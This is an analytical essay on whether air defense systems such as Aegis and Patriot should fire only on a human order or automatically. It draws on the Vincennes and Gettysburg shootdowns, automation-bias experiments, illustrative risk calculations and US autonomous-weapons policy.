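In semi-automatic mode, no missile launches until someone orders it. That rule does not ensure that the person has checked the track, has accurate information about it, or would notice if the computer was wrong. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control. But people made the decision to fire both when an Aegis cruiser shot down an airliner in 1988 and when another shot down a US Navy jet in 2024.

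A simple model shows how much protection the order to fire gives. Suppose the system presents a friendly aircraft as a threat. The crew may recognize the mistake in time (probability *c*), wrongly conclude that the track is hostile (*w*), or reach no conclusion before time runs out (*n*). The chance that the aircraft comes under fire is

*w* in semi-automatic mode, and *w* + *n* in automatic mode.

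If *c* is 50%, *w* is 30% and *n* is 20%, requiring a human order lowers the danger from 50% to 30%. The whole reduction comes from crews who haven't made up their minds, because a crew that has wrongly decided to fire will do so in either mode.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had reason to expect an attack. According to Kahn and colleagues, intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit USS Stark the year before.

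Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which compared the data that Aegis had recorded with what the crew remembered. In outline, it found the following:

1. The ship's radar picked up the airliner soon after takeoff, and the crew labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy".
2. An operator reported a Mode 2 IFF reply, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The recordings showed only a Mode 3 reply from the airliner, a kind that civilian aircraft give. The operator had probably left his IFF query pointed at the airport and received a reply from a military aircraft there.
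3. The ship radioed warnings and got no answer. Most went out on a military frequency that the airliner did not monitor.
4. Captain Will Rogers had said he would fire if the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles. He held fire at that distance, but his crew then told him that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed.
5. He authorized the shot when it was about 10 nautical miles away.

At launch, Aegis data showed the aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet at about 380 knots, the profile of an ordinary commercial flight. But the crew's reports described a fighter beginning an attack.

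#### Why did the crew think the airliner was descending?

The display is part of the answer. Aegis showed altitude as a number on a small readout beside the console, without indicating whether it was rising or falling. To recognize a climb, an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next while following other tracks and listening to several conversations. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude at all. A small arrow beside the number would have shown whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which was the most important thing to know.

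A change of track number may have added to the confusion. Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474. The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft, and when the data link matched the two tracks, the airliner became 4131. The link then gave 4474 to a distant US military aircraft that was descending. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway suggested that the captain asked about 4474 and that someone entered that number and correctly read out the military aircraft's altitude.

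The investigators emphasized psychology instead. They thought stress and the false Mode 2 report had convinced some of the crew that they were facing an F-14, and that one operator had then unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

The dispute matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. If an operator misread the right track, the Navy needed to train crews to check their expectations. Such skepticism would have helped little if the operator correctly read the wrong track, but a rule against quickly reusing track numbers would have helped. The reused number explains one wrong answer well but explains repeated reports of a descent less convincingly, so the most likely account combines the two. A wrong number may have started the error, and a crew expecting an attack didn't question it.

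Kahn and colleagues describe the shootdown as a case of bias against automation, in which Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian. The recorded altitude and IFF reply support the claim that Aegis worked correctly, but not that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Military aircraft can also send a Mode 3 reply, and the airliner's label on the ship remained "unknown, assumed enemy". It is also doubtful that the crew distrusted the computer, since they believed a reading that they thought came from it.

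### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made almost the opposite mistake 36 years later. Early on 22 December 2024, the ship was protecting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where US forces were fighting the Houthis of Yemen. The cruiser fired one missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet survived by ejecting before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

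The Gettysburg crew thought the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. The Houthis had launched missiles and drones at the carrier's group that night, sooner than the Americans expected, in response to US airstrikes a few hours earlier.

#### How the jets lost their identity

Several sources of information that could have identified the jets as friendly were broken or missing. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, failed from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. Greenwich time, roughly two hours before the shots. The ship's IFF equipment intermittently showed outdated replies or failed to display encrypted Mode 5 replies. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the engagement because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble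 with its radar.

Planning added to the confusion. The air defense plan for the night had not reached every unit, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain. Observers on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared on the ship's displays as "unknown" rather than "friendly".

The watchstanders did not know that the IFF system was faulty, which made a missing reply weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose that a track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and that missiles never reply. If working equipment shows a reply from 95% of friendly jets, a track with no reply has about a 5% chance of being friendly. If a fault cuts that proportion to 50%, the chance rises to about 33%. In this illustrative case, a crew that believed its equipment was working could reason correctly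 and still be far too confident that the track was a missile.

#### What did the Navy conclude about the decision to fire?

The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. Press accounts of that version do not name the engagement mode or the doctrine statements in force, but Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that the captain's decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent". That finding would make little sense if the ship had fired under Auto-Special without him, so a person very probably ordered both shots.

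The investigators also found that watchstanders across the carrier's group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", so lack of time does not excuse the error the way it might in a ballistic missile attack. But information held somewhere among several ships and aircraft isn't necessarily on the captain's screen. The investigators found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, so he had a real decision to make but had to base it on an inaccurate picture.

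Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticized people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This overreliance is automation bias, and it occurred even though the crew had to order each shot.

#### Why did nobody stop the second missile?

Navy crews are supposed to give "forceful backup", which means speaking up when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. The Navy's summary of the findings, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists the lack of forceful backup on the cruiser as a contributing cause.

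People outside the cruiser noticed the error too. Air Force Times reports that the strike group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on what others had called a cruise missile, and that a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the watch for the strike group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so the order came too late to protect either jet. The investigators thought that the admiral in charge of the group should have stepped in before the second shot, but he would have had about a minute at most to understand the first shot and react.

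More practice might have made this easier. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. One officer told investigators that the joint training had gone through a list of tasks and left no time to try another method when one failed.

Officials told TWZ that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. They had found that the problem with how IFF worked with other systems affected ships throughout the fleet. A captain on another ship could therefore have seen the same misleading picture.

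The two cruisers' errors differed in where the accurate information was:

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the crew believed | An Iranian F-14 was attacking | Cruise missiles were attacking |
| What the ship's systems held | Correct altitude and speed | Faulty IFF data, and tracks labeled "unknown" |
| Main misunderstanding | What the aircraft was doing | Whether the identification equipment was working |
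| Human decision | The captain authorized the shot | The captain decided to engage |
| Missed chance to correct it | Comparing altitude readings | Questioning the missing replies, or a cease-fire order |

Requiring human approval did not prevent either error. A rule that would have helped on Vincennes, such as "trust the recorded data", could have made matters worse on Gettysburg.

### Friendly aircraft lost over Kuwait in 2026

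Three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. All six people on board survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

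Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspect that at least one Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15s, although "air defenses" might suggest a Patriot battery, which Kuwait also operates. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* reports that the shots appear to have come from within visual range, which makes a mistaken identification harder to understand.

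CENTCOM said in March that it was investigating the cause. In May, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the losses only as friendly fire. A later edition, *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, refers to an inspector general's September report on equipment losses, but that report covers April to June.

No official finding has established the cause, so the incident is not reliable evidence about engagement modes. If the suspicion about the fighter is correct, the incident is another case in which a person chose to fire, possibly from close enough to see the target.

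### Did the Army trust the machine and the Navy trust its people?

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organization can build automation bias into its practices. The two systems can automate similar tasks, but the researchers write that the Army showed "a bias towards the system" with Patriot and the Navy showed "a bias towards the human" with Aegis.

The evidence about the Navy concerns staffing and training as well as accidents. Several qualified sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may not be working properly and recommends having other aircraft look at a contact that does not answer.

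The same manual adds that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor could therefore follow the manual's skeptical advice about equipment and still treat silence as proof of hostility. An organization can leave a decision to people and still tell them in advance how to resolve their doubts.

The Army's manuals and the Navy norm that Montgomery reported support the contrast well as a description of official preferences. The contrast is much weaker as an explanation of accidents, because Kahn and colleagues had essentially two episodes to compare, the Patriot fratricides of 2003 and the Vincennes shootdown of 1988, and the services differed in many other ways. A cruiser has a larger team in one room, its captain has more experience than most officers in a Patriot shelter, and it faces a different mix of targets.

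The individual cases also make the contrast less clear. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was probably in semi-automatic mode. In the Gettysburg shootdown, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their study, a crew from the Navy, the service that supposedly favored human judgment, trusted its equipment too much.

The accidents also can't show which practice is safer. If the Navy always has a person order the shot, every mistaken Aegis shot will involve a human decision, no matter how good those decisions usually are. A fair comparison would need the number of engagements under each arrangement and the number of times a person prevented a mistaken one, but crews rarely have reason to publicize a shot they decided not to take. Two accidents are enough to refute the claim that human approval guarantees sound judgment, but not to measure how much human approval helps.

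### What experiments show about approval and veto

Researchers call it "management by consent" when a system needs human approval before each action, and "management by exception" when it acts unless a human vetoes the action. The first resembles semi-automatic mode, and the second automatic mode.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in an experiment published in 2002. Twelve participants each supervised one, two or four simulated drones that were looking for targets. The computer's advice was always right in half the conditions and right 95% of the time in the other half. Participants performed clearly better under management by consent than under either of the other arrangements.

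This result only modestly supports semi-automatic mode. The study split 12 people between two levels of accuracy, so one or two unusual participants could have influenced the outcome. The participants supervised drones and did not have to decide whether an approaching aircraft was about to kill them. At 95% accuracy, they also saw few mistakes that could test their judgment.

Other experiments suggest that people judge a machine's recommendations less well when the machine is usually right. In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 participants do a simulated targeting task in which they matched enemy targets with friendly units. In one condition, the computer only organized the information. In three others, it also recommended choices. The computer was right either 60% or 80% of the time. When it was wrong, recommendations hurt people's accuracy more than organized information did,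 and the difference was greater when the computer was right 80% of the time.

In semi-automatic engagement, the computer ranks the targets and recommends a shot to the crew. If the result carries over to air defense, making the computer more accurate would reduce the number of bad recommendations but also make the crew less likely to catch those that remained. Overall safety could still improve, though the crew's approval would add less protection. For example, if errors fell from 20 in 1,000 tracks to 5, and the proportion the crew caught fell from 60% to 40%, the crew would catch two errors instead of 12, and the number of uncaught errors would fall from eight to three.

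Vetoes depend on noticing that something is wrong, and automation can also make people less likely to notice. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, students monitored a simulated cockpit with or without an automated aid. The gauges were always right, and the aid was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who monitored the same events without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

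The failure to respond resembles a crew in automatic mode that does not notice a bad track, and following wrong advice resembles a crew in semi-automatic mode that approves one. But the participants were students with little at stake and much less training than a Patriot or Aegis crew, so the 65% figure is not an estimate of how often a trained operator would approve a false track.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who also led the comparison of Patriot and Aegis, tested aircraft identification more directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with suggestions from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. This gives some support to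 Hawley's argument for deep expertise over short courses, since a little familiarity could be worse than none. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, so they couldn't use a radio or consult colleagues, and they weren't facing an approaching missile.

None of these experiments tested a qualified crew at a real console with friendly jets overhead. They show that approval and veto can both fail in predictable ways, but they are much less useful for estimating how often either would fail in combat.

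In the simple model at the start of this section, a crew is equally likely to judge a track correctly under consent and under exception. But having to order each shot may raise that likelihood by keeping operators more involved, or lower it by overloading them during a large attack.

### Has air defense made a minimal human role seem acceptable?

Bode and Watts argue from the history of air defense that human control has become "meaningless" in some situations, in two senses. The systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate properly, and each new task that militaries hand to the machine reduces what people mean by human control.

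Bode and Watts argue that as militaries used air defense systems for decades, they came to accept a small human role as appropriate without ever openly deciding to. They base this on a catalog of 28 systems and a closer study of four that were involved in shootdowns of civilian or friendly aircraft. Their argument matters for international talks on autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners want a legal requirement for "meaningful human control". If a treaty adopted that phrase, governments could still interpret it to mean little more than a person pressing a button.

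The Gettysburg incident, which happened after the argument was made, supports part of it. The ship's captain had the formal authority to decide but lacked the understanding needed to make his decision a reliable check. Patriot's history also fits the argument, because the Army kept automatic engagement after its own tests and two fatal errors had exposed problems with the operators' role.

Vincennes fits Bode and Watts's argument less well, although it is one of their cases. Its crew gathered information, warned the aircraft, waited and decided to fire, rather than passively watching a machine select and fire at a target. Active control can therefore go wrong too, so a move away from it cannot by itself explain the loss of the airliner. Bode and Watts could fairly answer that the crew depended on information processed by a complex machine, and that this dependence also limits human control.

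The four systems studied were all involved in disasters, so they can show how control fails but not how often it works. The catalog also shows what systems can do rather than what crews normally let them do, and the two differ considerably on Aegis ships.

The claim that the norm is unspoken is also only partly right. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's public policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It explicitly allows supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle one by one. The United States told the UN talks in 2018 that the aim should be for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, which does not always require manual control. On that view, a captain can exercise judgment by deciding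 beforehand what a ship may fire at. Bode and Watts would object that such a decision cannot take account of the particular aircraft that later appears.

One proposed test for meaningful control is more useful than simply requiring human approval. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine instead of trusting it too much. They should also be able to abort an attack. On Gettysburg, the crew failed the first condition because they did not know about the IFF fault, and the second because they thought the friendly jets had landed. It is harder to say whether they met the third. The Navy found that people had enough time and information to question the track, but people seldom question equipment they have no reason to think is broken.

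## When is automatic engagement the safer choice?

Automatic engagement is safer when more missiles are coming than people can handle in time and few friendly aircraft are near enough for the computer to mistake for missiles. Even Hawley, who had warned against Patriot's automatic mode since 1992, thinks operators clearly need a high level of automation in a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive together, because they could not approve every shot in time.

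### How many missiles can a crew handle by hand?

A ship under attack by low-flying missiles has very little warning because the horizon hides them. By the horizon formula used earlier, a radar 15 m above the sea first detects a missile flying at 5 m from about 25 km (4.12 × (√15 + √5)). A missile covers that distance in about 84 seconds at 300 m per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 30 seconds at 850 m per second.

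The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose the ship must destroy each missile at least 5 km away, its interceptors average 1 km per second, the radar needs 5 seconds to form a firm track, and an operator needs 8 seconds to check a track and order a shot. These are round numbers for illustration.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 84 seconds | 30 seconds |
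| From the horizon to 5 km away | 67 seconds | 24 seconds |
| After subtracting the interceptor's flight | 62 seconds | 19 seconds |
| After subtracting the time to form a track | 57 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Missiles one operator can engage if they arrive together | 7 | 1 |

If six of the faster missiles arrived together, the operator could order a shot at only one, and the ship would have to stop the other five with decoys and short-range guns. In automatic mode, the computer could start engaging all six as soon as it had firm tracks, limited only by how many interceptors the ship can launch and guide at once.

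If the operator decided faster, taking 4 seconds per track, they could engage three of the fast missiles, but 4 seconds is barely enough to read a track's speed and height. Semi-automatic mode would still require a human order for each shot, but the operator would do little checking before giving it.

More warning time helps more than faster operators. Doubling the radar's height to 30 m would extend its horizon to about 32 km and add 22 seconds of warning against the slower missile, or 8 against the faster one. A radar aircraft overhead could add much more. However, a commander who fears chemical warheads will want to intercept missiles farther away, which leaves less time. The Defense Science Board notes that the coalition wanted high-altitude intercepts in Iraq in 2003 because of this concern about chemical warheads.

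### What happened to USS Stark

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The crew had been following the aircraft and had tried to reach it by radio, but did not realize that it had fired until a lookout saw a missile just before impact. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, so it did not fire.

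An Exocet flies at roughly 300 m per second, the slower speed in the table, and an alert operator could easily have handled two of them. But the crew did not notice the missiles, and requiring a person to order each shot gives no protection against a threat that nobody has noticed. In automatic mode, Phalanx might have found the missiles and fired while the officers were still wondering about the aircraft.

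The gun might also not have had a clear shot. It stood above the hangar near the stern, where the ship's superstructure could block its view ahead, and the ship had not turned to clear its line of fire.

The officers also had an understandable reason not to keep the gun ready to fire by itself. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and the Gulf was full of airliners, helicopters and neutral ships. A captain who left Phalanx in automatic for a whole deployment would have accepted months of risk to that traffic for a few minutes of protection. The attack on the Stark is therefore a strong argument for being able to switch to automatic quickly when an armed aircraft approaches, but a weaker one for leaving the gun in automatic all the time.

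### A one-in-a-million error over Iraq

The risk to friendly aircraft depends on how many times the computer could misclassify one. If each of the coalition's roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the 2003 war had detected each of the 41,000 coalition flights once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations. Most flights never came near most batteries, but a battery that did detect an aircraft could classify it many times as it flew past. The Defense Science Board puts the possible observations "in the millions".

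Suppose Patriot misclassified a friendly aircraft as a missile in one of every million observations. Over 2.5 million observations, it would produce two or three false targets on average, with about a 92% chance of at least one. Over 5 million, it would produce about five. Patriot faced only nine real missiles, so even with 99.9999% accuracy, it could have produced a comparable number of false targets.

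The error rate is an assumption, and the calculation treats each observation as a separate risk. Real errors probably cluster, because a jet on an unusual descent may confuse the same battery several times, or several batteries at once. Clustering could mean fewer incidents, with more misleading evidence in each. Even so, an error this rare would probably not appear in a test of a few thousand flights but could easily appear in a month of war.

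### How do raid size, traffic and time change the answer?

As in the earlier model of human approval, the two modes differ only for tracks that the crew has not judged when time runs out. Let *M* be the number of real missiles, *F* the number of friendly aircraft that the system mistakes for missiles, and *n* the share of tracks on which the crew reaches no decision. Then

- semi-automatic mode lets *nM* missiles pass without a shot
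- automatic mode fires at *nF* friendly aircraft that semi-automatic mode would have spared.

If *A* is the expected number of deaths from not firing at one missile, and *B* the number from firing at one friendly aircraft, automatic mode is safer when *MA* is greater than *FB*. The share *n* cancels out. Having less time makes the choice of mode matter more, but which mode is better depends on the balance of missiles and friendly aircraft. The values in the table are made up, except for the nine missiles in 2003.

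| Situation | Real missiles | False targets | No decision in time | Missiles left alone in semi-automatic | Extra friendly aircraft fired at in automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large raid, almost no friendly traffic | 20 | 0.01 | 50% | 10 | 0.005 |
| Large raid while friendly jets return | 20 | 2 | 50% | 10 | 1 |
| Iraq in 2003, the whole war | 9 | 5 | 20% | 1.8 | 1 |
| Heavy friendly traffic, attack unlikely | 0.01 | 1 | 20% | 0.002 | 0.2 |
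| Small, slow raid | 2 | 1 | 2% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The choice is easy in the first and fourth rows. Automatic mode is safer when a large raid arrives in an otherwise empty sky, and semi-automatic is safer when the sky is busy and an attack is unlikely. In the last row the choice hardly matters, because the crew has time to judge nearly every track.

The choice is much harder when a raid arrives while friendly jets are returning. If each unengaged missile kills ten people on average, semi-automatic mode leads to 100 deaths in this raid. Automatic mode is clearly safer if the aircraft it fires at is a fighter with two people aboard, but clearly worse if it is an airliner with 290. A commander needs to know what kind of traffic is nearby as well as how much.

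If an enemy missile and a mistaken shot do similar harm, these numbers slightly favor automatic mode even in the Iraq war, which damaged its reputation. The fratricides are better evidence against using one setting for a month in which real attacks took up a tiny part of the time. They don't prove on their own that automatic fire against ballistic missiles was the wrong choice.

The model leaves out the loss of skill that long use of automatic mode can cause, which would raise *n*.

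### Can a crew trust automation too little?

Most of the evidence from Patriot concerns crews who trusted the computer too much. Hawley also describes the opposite mistake, being "too closely on-the-loop", in which operators switch the system to automatic but interfere so often that it can't respond as fast as the attack requires.

Suppose a suspicious crew blocks the shot at every false target but also at one in ten real missiles. In the first row of the table, that crew would let two missiles through and save an average of 0.01 aircraft. In the fourth row, it would save one aircraft and let through an average of only 0.001 missiles. How suspicious a crew should be therefore depends on what is in the sky. This fits Hawley's view that trust in automation must always be specific to the situation, and that crews have to learn from experience when to trust it.

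Echo Battery's distrust of its screens and the Air Force's limits on Patriot after the F/A-18 shootdown suggest that accidents can make both crews and commanders trust the system too little.

Automatic fire doesn't reduce the need for good operators. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the crew cannot usefully check it. To use automatic mode only when it helps, a crew must recognize when a raid starts and ends, and which tracks are not part of it.

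### Switching by threat, sector or warning

Automatic fire can be limited to the tracks, places or hours that need it, but each of these limits depends on information that can be wrong.

A crew could let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles, which leave little time to decide, but require an order for everything else, as Patriot crews apparently could in 2003. This does not protect an aircraft that the computer misclassifies as a ballistic missile, as may have happened on 2 April that year.

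A crew could limit automatic fire by sector, allowing it only where friendly aircraft should not be. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for this purpose, alongside repairs to IFF. Aegis crews could write a similar limit into an Auto-Special statement. Corridors can work without a functioning transponder or a correct classification, but only if pilots reach them. Jets returning from a raid tend to come from the enemy's direction, where a ship's crew most wants automatic fire. A 50 km detour around that sector would take a jet flying at 0.25 km per second a little over three minutes, which is acceptable unless the jet is damaged or short of fuel.

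Crews could stay in semi-automatic mode until a satellite, a radar aircraft or another unit warned of a launch. If the nine missiles in Iraq had arrived separately and crews had used automatic mode for one hour around each, they would have had automatic fire against all nine while using it for only 9 of the 720 hours in a 30-day war, or an eightieth of the time. If five false targets had appeared at random over the 30 days, the expected number during those 9 hours would have been about 0.06.

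This looks the most attractive of the three in the example, but the example favors it by assuming that a warning came before every missile and that air traffic was no heavier during attacks. Short-range missiles may arrive almost as soon as the warning does, and aircraft may well be taking off or returning at the same time.

Switching modes also takes time. If an officer's order and the crew's response take 10 seconds, only 4 of the 14 seconds against the faster anti-ship missile remain. Crews would have to switch at the first sign of an attack rather than wait for the first track. Each switch also creates a new risk of mode confusion, so the whole chain of command has to know about it.

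Patriot's override time, the delay before an automatic shot, offers a compromise against slower threats. A 20-second delay would fit within the 57 seconds available against a 300 m/s missile and give the crew a chance to stop a mistaken shot. Against the faster missile, the delay would exceed the time available.

### What does recent combat show?

Phalanx is the clearest public example of a weapon whose mode depends on the size of the attack. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an operator normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic when more threats are coming than a human can track and engage. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, adds that ships have used Phalanx safely for decades, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

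The Phalanx has not always operated safely. In 1991, USS Jarrett's Phalanx, reportedly in automatic mode, hit USS Missouri. Horowitz does not identify the mode used in any particular Red Sea engagement. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely reportedly used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away. Automatic fire is plausible at that distance, but not certain.

There is less evidence about larger systems. Patriot crews in Ukraine have faced drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles in the same raids, with Ukrainian aircraft also flying over the country. Crews in the Gulf faced a similar mixture in 2026. It is unclear which modes these crews used. Militaries have good reason to keep that secret, since an enemy who knew when a battery fired automatically could try to fool it with decoys. The known friendly losses do not supply the missing evidence, because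 people very probably ordered the shots from USS Gettysburg in 2024, and no official finding explains the losses over Kuwait in 2026.

Public cases can show that automatic mode is dangerous in some conditions, but they probably undercount the times it saved a crew. The loss of a friendly aircraft leads to an inquiry, whereas there may be no public record of the mode used when automatic fire destroys a missile as intended.

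### What does US policy allow?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 exempts the kind of defense that Patriot and Aegis provide. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, reproduces and annotates the January 2023 revision in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023).

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before the military fields them. Weapons that an operator supervises do not need this extra review if they meet all of these conditions:

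- They select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people.
- They provide local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks".
- They defend an installation with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or other platform with people on board.

The second condition matches two parts of the earlier calculation. "Time-critical" covers the fast missile that leaves a crew 14 seconds, and "saturation" covers the six missiles that arrive together. The exemption has no condition for the third part, friendly traffic. An aircraft counts as materiel even with people inside, so the exemption can cover a weapon that might hit a friendly jet.

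These weapons are exempt only from the senior review. Developers still have to test them in realistic conditions and design them so that an engagement stays within the time and area that commanders intended. If a weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must stop the engagement or ask an operator for further input. The directive also requires a display that clearly shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, information that could have helped the tactical director on 2 April 2003.

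Horowitz defends the exemption, arguing that ordinary reviews have covered these weapons well enough for decades. He also notes that, despite a common misunderstanding, the directive doesn't require a "human in the loop" for each shot. In his view, the commander who authorizes Phalanx and the operator who switches it to automatic both exercise the human judgment the directive requires.

That argument works well for a gun that a sailor switches on as missiles approach, because the sailor has just looked at the threat, but less well for a Patriot battery that has been in automatic mode since before the current shift arrived. Hawley is blunter about "positive human control", an older and similar requirement, writing that nobody ever clearly defined it and that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console.

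The 2023 revision also loosened one condition. Scharre explains that the 2012 exemption covered only weapons located with the people they defended, who could physically shut them down after a malfunction. The current text also covers weapons elsewhere on a network. This allows a base to use a distant launcher with a better shot, but there may be nobody at that launcher who can physically shut it down.

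### Is the directive changing in 2026?

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September, within 90 days, and to review it every year. An opinion article published the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, described the update as still pending. No public report of a new version has followed, though the Pentagon could have issued one without publicity. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version available to the public.

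Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace in a letter to the defense secretary. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded system into causing it. Patriot's history supports the concern about friendly fire, since its operational tests exposed classification errors that the Army had not fixed by 2003.

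Other signs of the Pentagon's direction are mixed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revised targeting doctrine from April describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine presents this as a change from current practice, although air defense crews have supervised automatic fire for decades. In Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, the Pentagon's technology chief insists on "appropriate human judgment at every level". His wording is close to the directive's central phrase, which suggests that the phrase may survive.

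A looser directive would barely change when Patriot or Aegis may fire automatically, because the exemption already covers operator-supervised defense against fast or large attacks. Changes to the rules on testing and displays could affect crews more.
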